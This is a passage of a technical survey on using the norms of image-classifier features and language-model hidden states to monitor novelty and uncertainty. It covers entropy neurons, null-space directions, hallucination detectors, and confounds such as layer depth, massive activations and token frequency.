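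It may seem odd that a length the loss ignores should come to mean anything. But if lengthening $z$ doesn't change the loss $L$, then the gradient of the loss has no component along $z$:

$$\left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial z},\, z \right\rangle = 0.$$

A small step along the gradient therefore moves $z$ at right angles to itself, which makes it longer. For example, a vector of length 10 that moves 1 unit in this way ends up with length $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$. This is only an approximation because training adjusts weights rather than features, but the training images whose features changed most during training did end up with the largest norms, as predicted. Haas and colleagues conjecture that these images contain features common to many others, which would have received the most updates. If so, a new image with those features would also have a large norm.

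After 60 passes through CIFAR-10, the norm of a ResNet-18 trained in this way had an AUROC of 0.974 against house numbers and 0.887 against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like the familiar ones. At the 95% threshold, 14.8% of the house numbers and 55.4% of the CIFAR-100 images passed as familiar. The norm added little information beyond the output probabilities. Once Haas and colleagues scaled the features down to keep the softmax from saturating, the top probability reached AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.887 on the same two tests. The norm has one practical advantage, which is that it needs no scaling factor, while they had to tune theirs on test data.

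*T2FNorm* reports a larger change in the norms themselves. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average feature norm was 6.16 for familiar images and 5.43 for unfamiliar ones, a ratio of 1.13. Training with normalised features changed the averages to 0.90 and 0.15, a ratio of 6.01. When images were scored by their top softmax probability, computed from the unnormalised features, this training reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 53.4% to 19.7%. The share was 48.66% when the features were also normalised for scoring. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the improvement was modest, from 78.9% to 68.2%.

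Müller and Hein advise dividing out the norm when scoring, while *T2FNorm* warns against doing so. Each is right about its own networks, because the norm is the signal in a network trained for that purpose but interferes with scoring in most of the 44 public models. The training schemes show that a developer can make the norm informative on small image collections. Haas and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and claim success only for some architectures and datasets.

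### Monitoring a model that someone else trained

An overseer cannot tell from a downloaded model's architecture whether unfamiliar images will have smaller, equal or larger norms than familiar ones. The two ViT-B16 models in the table share an architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but the second was fine-tuned, in the last stage of training, with a different learning rate and different image alterations. It classified images slightly better, but its norms varied widely, and the Mahalanobis detector missed 69.8% of NINCO images, up from 31.3% with the first model. A similar update could make a threshold that worked on the previous version unreliable, without a drop in accuracy to signal the problem.

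Whether unfamiliar inputs appear to have shorter or longer vectors also depends on which examples are tested. Black squares and random noise are easy to generate, but in many of these models they have short vectors, unlike most unfamiliar photographs.

Dividing out the norm avoids having to know the direction, and Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, asked whether it is best to remove all of it. They replaced $z$ with

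$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta},$$

which changes the norm to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, with $\beta = 1$ every vector gets length 1, and with $\beta = 0.5$ a vector of length 16 gets length 4. The best value depended strongly on the model and the dataset. They devised a way to choose $\beta$ from familiar images alone, but the benefit was small. According to the conference slides for *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, the average share of OOD images accepted was 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$ and 36.0% with $\beta = 1$. For someone with an unknown image model, removing length altogether is a sensible default, and what remains is a detector based on direction. It needs labelled training images to compute the class averages, so it also loses the norm's main attraction.

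### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues object that detectors of this general type, even if they measured familiarity correctly, would not test whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based methods test whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training, and logit-based methods test whether the model's output is uncertain among the known classes. An input from a different source need not have distant features or produce an uncertain output.

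Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it images of dogs. The task didn't require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. To find out how well any feature-based detector could do on larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar features to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD datasets. Irrelevant directions in the feature space caused some of the remaining error. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

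Novelty is also an imperfect guide to error, as with the misspelled exam questions. An image from none of the known classes always gets a wrong label, but a blurred photograph of a cat is also out-of-distribution, and the label "cat" is still correct for it. Li and colleagues point out that people often want the model to classify such altered images correctly rather than flag them, and that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of sample outliers, it got better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.

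Some evidence links the norm to errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) describes networks trained to match the direction of a word vector for the correct label. The loss ignored the length of the output, much as in Haas and colleagues' scheme. Misclassified images and OOD images both got significantly shorter output vectors than correctly classified ones. Haas and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 test images by norm into 125 groups and found that accuracy rose almost steadily with the norm in the network trained on normalised features. The trend was much noisier in the ordinary network. In networks trained these ways, a short vector is a reason to doubt the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the image is OOD or just hard to classify.

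If errors are the main concern, other scores are probably better than activation norms. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared detectors on convolutional networks and a fine-tuned vision transformer. Scores based on output probabilities were best at detecting misclassified familiar images on both types of model. Under strong distribution shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features did better on the convolutional networks.

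The best reply to Li and colleagues is that their argument is strongest against networks trained only on the familiar classes. Pretraining on a very broad collection of images can teach a model what a dog looks like, even if its current task involves only cats and trucks. Barkley and colleagues tested this on 59 pairings of a pretrained model with a task, in vision and language, without retraining the models or using class labels. Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved as the models got better, and a simple Mahalanobis distance caught up with a more elaborate detector. With features from DINOv3-L, a large image model, the elaborate detector distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.943, close to what earlier work achieved by fine-tuning.

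Li and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They agree that scale helps, but on their hardest dataset DINOv2, a very large model from the previous generation, still left an error of more than 5% that no feature-based detector could remove. An AUROC of 0.943 also means that the detector ranks about 6% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order. An overseer might accept that as a first filter and send the flagged inputs for a closer look, reasoning that accuracy measured on familiar inputs doesn't predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. That argument depends on detectors that use the direction of a feature vector as well as its length.

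## How the final normalisation of a language model changes the meaning of the norm

In an image classifier, the norm of the last hidden vector multiplies every logit, so a larger norm gives a more confident prediction. Most language models remove this effect by rescaling the last hidden state just before they compute the logits. The norm can still affect their confidence through a different mechanism, in which a larger norm means less confidence.

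### What the rescaling removes

Two versions of the rescaling are common. LayerNorm, which OpenAI's GPT-2 models from 2019 use, subtracts the mean of the entries in a hidden state $h$ and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The constant $\epsilon$, about $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and $\beta$:

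$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), modern models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm.

Apart from $\epsilon$, the denominator in RMSNorm is the norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The toy hidden state $(3, -4, 12)$ has a norm of 13, so the denominator is 7.51 and the division gives $(0.40, -0.53, 1.60)$. Multiplying the hidden state by ten raises the norm to 130 but gives the same result, and therefore the same logits, except for a difference due to $\epsilon$. If the squared entries average 1, doubling the hidden state changes the result by about four parts in a million.

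LayerNorm cancels multiplication in the same way, and also cancels any constant added to every entry. Adding 100 to each entry of the toy vector raises its norm from 13 to about 180 without changing the output. In a LayerNorm model, part of the raw norm may therefore have no effect on the prediction.

The classifier argument depended on cross-entropy loss rewarding longer feature vectors. Lengthening a language model's whole last hidden state doesn't lower its loss, so the argument no longer gives a reason to expect larger norms on familiar inputs. The norm could still be informative. Haas and colleagues divided out the norm while training their image classifiers, and it still came to track familiarity as a by-product.

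The cancellation also applies only to the last hidden state. Earlier layers normalise their input but add their output to the unnormalised running sum. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum, it turns a hidden state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees and one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. A large norm partway through the model therefore means that later additions of the same size change the hidden state's direction less.

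An overseer who wants to use the norm of the final hidden state has to measure it before the final normalisation, because RMSNorm's division gives every hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B a length of almost exactly $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ before the multiplication by $\gamma$. Some architectures fix the norm at every layer, so it would carry no information at any of them.

### How an ignored component lowers confidence

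The matrix that turns the normalised hidden state into logits is the unembedding matrix, $W$. Suppose that, with $\gamma$ folded into it, $W$ ignores some directions completely. The hidden state then splits into a part $r$ that the logits read and a part $n$, at right angles to $r$, that they ignore. With RMSNorm, and leaving out $\epsilon$, the logits are

$$z = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + \|n\|^2}}.$$

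The ignored part is absent from the numerator because $Wn = 0$, but it still enlarges the denominator. If $r$ has length 10 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0 on its own, an ignored part of length 17.3 doubles the norm and halves the logits:

| Length of read part | Length of ignored part | Norm | Logits | Probability of top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 20 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 |
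| 20 | 0 | 20 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and only the confidence changes. In a classifier, doubling the norm had the opposite effect. The total norm is still a poor guide to confidence, because in the last row a norm of 20 goes with a top probability of 0.665 in one case and 0.867 in the other.

The effect on confidence depends on the ignored share of the norm, $s = \|n\|/\|h\|$. Compared with a hidden state that has no ignored part, the logits are multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$. A share of 0.3 shrinks them by less than 5%, and a share of 0.87 halves them, so the ignored part must be a large fraction of the hidden state to affect confidence much.

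### Neurons that write to the ignored directions

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that real models work partly in this way. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number to the hidden state. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with long output vectors that seemed to do little to the logits. For an output vector $w$ they computed

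$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$ and the variance runs over the vocabulary. A low value means that the neuron pushes all the logits by similar amounts. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so such a push hardly changes the probabilities.

A few neurons combined a low value with an unusually long output vector. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they did nothing useful. Other researchers had already named these neurons entropy neurons, because raising their activation changes the output entropy more than raising the activation of other neurons does. Nobody had shown how they produce this larger change in entropy.

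Stolfo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to find which directions have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The decomposition describes a matrix as a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. A step of length 1 along a direction with a singular value of 0.01 moves the logits a distance of only 0.01. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th of the 768 directions. The directions beyond the drop form what they call an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to it.

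They then tested whether these neurons work through LayerNorm. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this while holding the LayerNorm denominator at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only directly. They used 25,600 tokens of web text and tested six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

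Similar neurons appeared in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, the largest model tested. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism does not depend on LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may explain some of this variation. A small Pythia model trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than an otherwise identical one trained without it.

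The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, acts as a hedge against confident errors. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly and rose sharply on some that it got confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. But the neuron is also active on correct predictions, so its activity alone does not indicate an error.

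### Hedging on repeated text

Repeated text shows more clearly when the hedging occurs. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, with each passage appearing twice in a row. During the second copy, the model can predict the next token by looking up what followed the current one in the first copy. Its loss and output entropy drop sharply, but the activation of neuron 2378 rises. When Stolfo and colleagues held that activation at its average from the first copy, output entropy fell by up to a further 70%. On ordinary web text with a repeated six-token phrase, it fell by up to 20%.

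The signal comes from induction heads, the parts of the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Redirecting the attention of the most important induction head to the start of the text, where inactive heads tend to attend, cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Another entropy neuron, number 2870, is active mainly at the start of a repetition, when copying is most likely to be wrong. For example, if "Mr. Smith" appears early in a text, a later "Mr." may well introduce somebody else.

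Neuron 2378 lowers the model's confidence at any given token, but it is most active on repeated text, where the model is unusually confident and usually right. If its output makes up much of the ignored component, that component will be longest at some of the tokens where output entropy is lowest. An overseer who learned from the ablations that more activity means less confidence would then mistake a large norm at those tokens for a sign of low confidence.

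The sign of the effect can also differ between neurons. During the second copy, suppressing neurons 584 and 2123 slightly raised output entropy, so their normal activity made the model more confident. This is possible because adding a vector that opposes the existing ignored component shortens that component.

### Changes in confidence that the norm does not capture

Stolfo and colleagues also found a second group, token frequency neurons, which change confidence without relying on the norm. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which helps to control how close the output distribution is to the overall token frequencies. Predicting tokens by their overall frequency is a sensible fallback when a language model has little information about what comes next. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the output distribution was closer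 to these frequencies when its entropy was higher.

One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer, moves the output towards the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because, on average, the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. These neurons write to directions that change the logits directly, and they can make a prediction less confident without lengthening the ignored component. Whether a token's frequency affects the norm itself is a separate question. Later work, including *Emergent Specialization* (2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (2025), studies neurons that disproportionately influence the prediction of rare tokens.

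A model of GPT-2's size trained with the public modded-nanogpt code learned to store much of its uncertainty in individual coordinates. Its unembedding matrix has no constant term for each token, so the model has to represent overall token frequencies elsewhere, and it does this mostly in coordinate 275 of its 768. Neurons that respond to a specific fact can raise this coordinate, and those that respond to ambiguous contexts can lower it. If the whole normalised hidden state, with its length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, pointed down this coordinate, the model would predict roughly the overall token frequencies. A mixture of about half coordinate 275 and a quarter each of coordinates 360 and 573 reproduces those frequencies almost perfectly. Its cross-entropy against the true frequencies is 7.73, compared with a best possible value of 7.66 and 10.8 for equal probabilities across all tokens.

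The choice of coordinate was an accident. Before training, the random vector for the word "the", which makes up 3.4% of the text, had an extreme value of $-3.72$ in that coordinate. The vectors for words that often follow "the" moved towards that value, the neurons then pushed most inputs the same way, and the pattern reinforced itself.

In this model, the final normalisation gives the hidden state a fixed length, so the more of it lies along the uncertainty coordinates, the less remains for favouring particular tokens. The total norm does not show how that length is divided. Computing the norm also squares the entries, which discards their sign, so pushes towards certainty and towards uncertainty both add to it. These findings come from one small model trained for 600 steps, and other models may store uncertainty differently.

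### What later studies changed

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues give strong causal evidence for the entropy-neuron mechanism. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each LayerNorm's standard deviation, which varies from token to token, with a fixed average, so the hidden state's length could no longer damp the logits. In GPT-2 Medium, suppressing the three main entropy neurons then no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident, as its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think that disabling these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. The models otherwise performed almost as well as before, with GPT-2 XL's loss rising by about 0.03, so the mechanism seems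 to refine predictions but not to be essential to them.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found entropy neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, however, their output vectors were shorter than those of other neurons, so searching for long output vectors, as in GPT-2, would miss them. These neurons also affect whether a model copies from its context, so activity in the null space reflects more than confidence. Tighidet and colleagues gave models false statements, such as one placing Paris in Italy, and then asked for the same fact. Some of Llama-3-8B's answers matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge. Disabling the entropy neurons turned 6.2% of these answers into copies of the statement, compared with 0.2% for randomly chosen neurons.

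*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) raises the same doubt about specificity. It used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity in these directions, which account for a substantial part of the hidden state's norm. One pair of components correlated strongly with output entropy, but others did not, and a single norm would combine them all.

Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain why models become more or less confident when developers train them to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. Since it compared weights rather than activations, the same neurons might still be active on different inputs after training. But an overseer can't assume that the norm before the final normalisation will change when this training changes a model's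 confidence.

### The ignored norm as a monitor

If entropy neurons fully explained the link between the norm and uncertainty, the length of the component that the unembedding ignores would be a better uncertainty signal than the total norm, and that component's share of the total would be better still. The total norm also includes the length of the component that the unembedding reads, which the final normalisation would cancel if there were no ignored component. The share also directly determines how much the logits shrink.

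It is less clear that the ignored share would give an overseer new information, because output entropy already reflects the shrinkage. The ignored share could help to separate two causes of a flat prediction. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 may arise because nothing in the hidden state strongly favours one token, or because a large ignored component has damped logits of 4, 2 and 0. Output entropy is 1.20 bits in both cases, but the ignored share is 0 in the first and 0.87 in the second. Experiments would need to test whether damped predictions are wrong more often than undamped ones with the same entropy.

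"Ignored" may also be too strong a word. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested ten models of up to 8 billion parameters, replacing the part of the last hidden state along the bottom 5% of the unembedding's singular directions with its average value. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much as those random changes.

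This can happen because most logits belong to implausible tokens. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of about 50%. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 shifts the odds to 73% against 27%. Doing the same to two tokens with almost no probability moves the logits just as far but barely affects the prediction. Xu found that the bottom directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. A tenth of the documents account for most of the extra loss. Xu held the normalisation's scale fixed, so the extra loss does not come from damping, and it persisted when the scale could vary. The 5% band is three to five times as wide as the null space that Stolfo and colleagues used, so a narrower set of directions might come closer to having no effect on predictions.

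*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the ignored share as a monitor. It defines the Dark Matter Ratio as the share of a hidden state's norm that lies along the bottom 5% of directions. Its detector, DarkLens, uses this ratio to detect answers and summaries that a source text does not support, and a larger ratio lowers the hallucination score.

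Their reason is that these directions help the model use its context. In four layers of Qwen3-8B, they shuffled the components along these directions between the tokens of a passage, then restored each hidden state's original norm. Before the shuffle, the model preferred an answer from the passage over a conflicting fact from memory in 88% of cases. After it, the model did so in 22%, compared with 81% after a comparable shuffle of other directions. Recall of facts about cities, with no passage to read, hardly changed. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%.

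This seems to contradict Tighidet and colleagues, who found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The results may differ because the two groups studied different layers. Entropy neurons write in the last layer, which is followed only by the final normalisation and the logits, whereas attention heads in later layers can still read what an earlier layer holds in the same directions. If so, even the share of the norm within one subspace means different things in different layers, and the overseer has to know which layer it comes from.

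On models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, DarkLens beat every competing detector on long-form questions for all three models tested, and on one-sentence news summaries for five of six. But it combines the ratio with a second score for how much the model relies on memory, so these results do not show how the ratio would perform alone. Kuleshova and colleagues also choose the layer and the number of directions on a small validation set, so a new model would need some labelled examples.

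Other detectors use the same directions but keep the whole vector. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on labelled answers to recognise hallucinations from the hidden state's components along the bottom 5% of directions. On two question sets and two models, its AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.894, compared with 0.595 to 0.758 for randomly chosen directions. The bottom directions evidently hold information about whether an answer is correct, but the length of the component may not, because the network could use every coordinate and its sign.

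The part of the last hidden state that the logits read strongly also contains information about correctness. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) trained separate probes on this part and on the part the logits read weakly. The probe on the weakly read part predicted correctness well by itself, but a probe on the full hidden state was barely better than one on the strongly read part alone.

Nobody appears to have tested the length of the ignored component on its own as a general signal of uncertainty. A fair test would group predictions by output entropy and check whether the ignored share separates right predictions from wrong ones within each group. It would also have to include repeated text, where the hedging neurons are active and the model is usually right.

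## Depth, position, token frequency and length as rival explanations

The norms of a language model's hidden states vary for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. They usually grow from layer to layer. The first token of a text often has a very large norm, rare words may have larger norms than common ones, and any total over tokens rises with the length of the text. An overseer who ignores these effects may flag prompts for their punctuation or vocabulary. The specificity condition requires that the norm still reflects uncertainty or novelty after the overseer has corrected for them. Depth is easy to correct for, but word frequency is much harder because rare words are part of what makes a text unfamiliar.

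### Depth

When a layer adds an update $u$ to a hidden state $h$, the squared norm becomes

$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \|u\|^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so the norm falls only if the update points against the hidden state enough to make $h \cdot u$ less than $-\|u\|^2/2$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost at right angles, so the middle term is close to zero and the norm grows. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) works out the simplest case, in which the hidden state starts with length 1 and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The norm after $l$ layers is then $\sqrt{1 + l}$, or about 5.7 after 32 layers.

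Growth of this kind slows with depth. The first layer lengthens the hidden state by 41% and the thirty-second by less than 2%. Growth in real models is often steadier. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2-XL and found growth of about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. To produce that growth, an update at right angles to the hidden state would have to be 30% as long as the hidden state, whereas an update in the same direction would need only 4.5% of its length. The updates they measured were too short to have been entirely at right angles, so part of each must have pointed along the hidden state.

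Heimersheim and Turner suspect that the norm's growth across layers is useful to the model. Each layer receives a normalised copy of the hidden state, so it has little information about how long a vector it would need to cancel something an earlier layer wrote. It is easier to write new information slightly larger, so that it outweighs the old. They are unsure about the details, and the norm fell over some layers in several of the other models they tried.

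The rate also varies a good deal between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) measured growth factors per layer of 1.111 in GPT-2 small, 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The Qwen3 rate can't be extrapolated to the whole network, because it would compound to a factor of about 26,000 over 36 layers, while the norm grew only 4.4-fold across the layers the paper analysed.

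To correct for depth, an overseer can compare each norm with the usual norm at the same layer:

$$z_l = \frac{\log\|h_l\| - m_l}{s_l}$$

Here $m_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log norm at layer $l$ over some reference text. The logarithm suits norms that grow by a percentage from layer to layer. If typical norms are 50 at one layer and 200 at a later one, hidden states with norms of 60 and 240 are both 20% above typical, and their log norms are above typical by the same amount. The correction requires one run over unlabelled text for each version of the model. Its main drawback is that it measures how unusual a norm is relative to the reference text, so computer code would look unusual if the reference text were news articles.

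Even after the correction, the norms at 32 layers are not 32 independent pieces of evidence. Because the hidden state is a running sum, an unusually long update at layer 3 remains in later layers unless one of them cancels it. Measuring the growth from one layer to the next would reduce this problem, but it would make later layers look inactive when the hidden state is already long. An update of length 5 at right angles to the hidden state lengthens a state of length 10 by 12%, but a state of length 20 by only 3%.

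### Position

The first token of a text often has a norm hundreds of times larger than the norms of the tokens that follow. Sun, Chen and colleagues traced this to a few extreme entries, which they named massive activations, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In one hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry had a magnitude of 2,622 and the median entry 0.2. A hidden state whose 4,096 entries all had a magnitude of 0.2 would have a norm of $0.2 \times 64 = 12.8$, so changing one entry to 2,622 would make the norm about 200 times as large.

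These massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their average values, the model's accuracy on five standard tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting them to zero reduced it to 36.75%. The model therefore depends on these activations but uses them as constants. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same stability in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's norm was much the same for inputs from different tasks once the massive activation had appeared.

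*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why position matters more than content. In the attention step of each layer, a token gathers information from itself and from earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so the step only multiplies it by a fixed matrix, whatever the prompt. This turns its hidden state towards a particular direction. One or two early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, roughly square the component along that direction and add the huge result to a few coordinates. These massive activations persist until blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding matching values with the opposite sign. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but these tokens rarely did so elsewhere.

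Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text. An unusually short vector in first position might therefore indicate a token the model barely learned, though this would be a very narrow novelty detector.

The squaring account assumes that a certain function inside the block passes its inputs on almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They identify a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the block's input, which in LLaMA-3.2-1B is coordinate 894. In one string of randomly chosen tokens, this coordinate was 8.8 for the first token and between about $-0.8$ and 1.0 for the other four. They then fed the block random vectors that represented no text, and it produced massive activations whenever the largest value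 was at coordinate 894. On either account, the first token's norm is large because of its position rather than its meaning.

The same tokens are often attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Normalisation turns hidden states with massive activations into nearly identical vectors, which give attention a stable default target. But a model doesn't need massive activations to have attention sinks or to predict text well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with different arrangements of normalisation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

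| Normalisation | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before each block (the usual design) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| After each block, and on attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| An entry-by-entry squashing function instead | 10.0 | 153 |

Ordinary training choices also affected the largest activation. It rose to 12,275 without weight decay and fell to 1,848 with twice as much training text. A developer could change either setting for unrelated reasons and greatly shift the norms of a few tokens.

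An overseer who cannot retrain the model can leave out the affected tokens, but must first identify them. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that massive activations occur only at the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B and Phi-2 they occur at various punctuation marks and weak words such as "and" and "of". The LLaMA2-7B pattern could mislead a monitor that reads the last token of each prompt. The closing full stop of a one-sentence prompt is also its first, so it may have a huge norm, while the closing full stop of a two-sentence prompt would have an ordinary one.

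It may be better to leave out the affected coordinates, which are the same for every input (1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B). Replacing their massive values with averages did not harm the model, so ignoring them should lose little information, and the monitor could still read every token. Heimersheim and Turner found that padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a common length, also have irregular norms, so a monitor should skip those too.

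In many vision transformers, massive activations also appear at image patches whose location changes from picture to picture. These high-norm patches often lie in plain background, so a monitor that averages over patches may respond more to empty sky than to an unfamiliar object in front of it. Some newer vision transformers have extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that registers also hold values that don't depend on the image, and concluded that they act as constants much as massive activations do.

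### Token frequency

Before the first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, its input embedding. Rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence for this and also measures how far each embedding moved from its average position during later training. In two families of text-generating models, this distance had a correlation of about $-0.5$ with the logarithm of token frequency, so the embeddings of common tokens tended to move less. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in missing words, the correlations were about $-0.2$ and 0.1. These figures describe movement during training rather than length, but they show that a frequency effect in one type of model may be weak or absent in another.

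A monitor reads hidden states, which also depend on context, and the evidence conflicts on how their norms vary with word frequency. Most of it comes from BERT, an older model that, like EuroBERT, fills in missing words. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) describes one study in which the norm fell as words became more common. Another study found a correlation between norm and frequency and proposed discounting the norms of common words, because the usual similarity measure made those words look too dissimilar. That measure divides by the norms, so discounting them makes sense only if common words had longer vectors.

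Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. For all the occurrences $x$ of one token, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|^2 + V,$$

where $V$ is the variance summed over coordinates. The left side describes the length of a typical occurrence. The first term on the right is the squared length of the average vector, which is short when the occurrences point in different directions. At layer 6 of BERT, the words "once" and "winked" have almost the same mean squared norm, 494 and 486. The squared length of the average vector is 240 for "once" and 405 for "winked", because the hidden state of "once" varies much more with context.

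The same pattern held across about 12 million hidden states from a collection of books. As tokens became more common, the length of their average vector fell and the variance rose, but the mean squared norm stayed nearly flat. A runtime monitor measures individual occurrences, so the mean squared norm is the relevant quantity, and it suggests that frequency hardly affects norms in the middle of BERT. But BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of every layer, which keeps norms similar across tokens. GPT-2 and most later language models normalise only the input to each block. In GPT-2, the mean squared norm varied more between tokens, so the BERT result is weak evidence about the models an overseer would monitor now.

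Frequency can also affect what BERT adds to a hidden state. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the norm of each token's transformed vector in the attention step, before the model weights and adds these vectors. They found a rank correlation of 0.75 between this norm and a word's frequency rank, counted from most to least common, or 0.69 without punctuation and special tokens. Rarer words therefore tended to have longer vectors, even though Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found little difference in the hidden states themselves.

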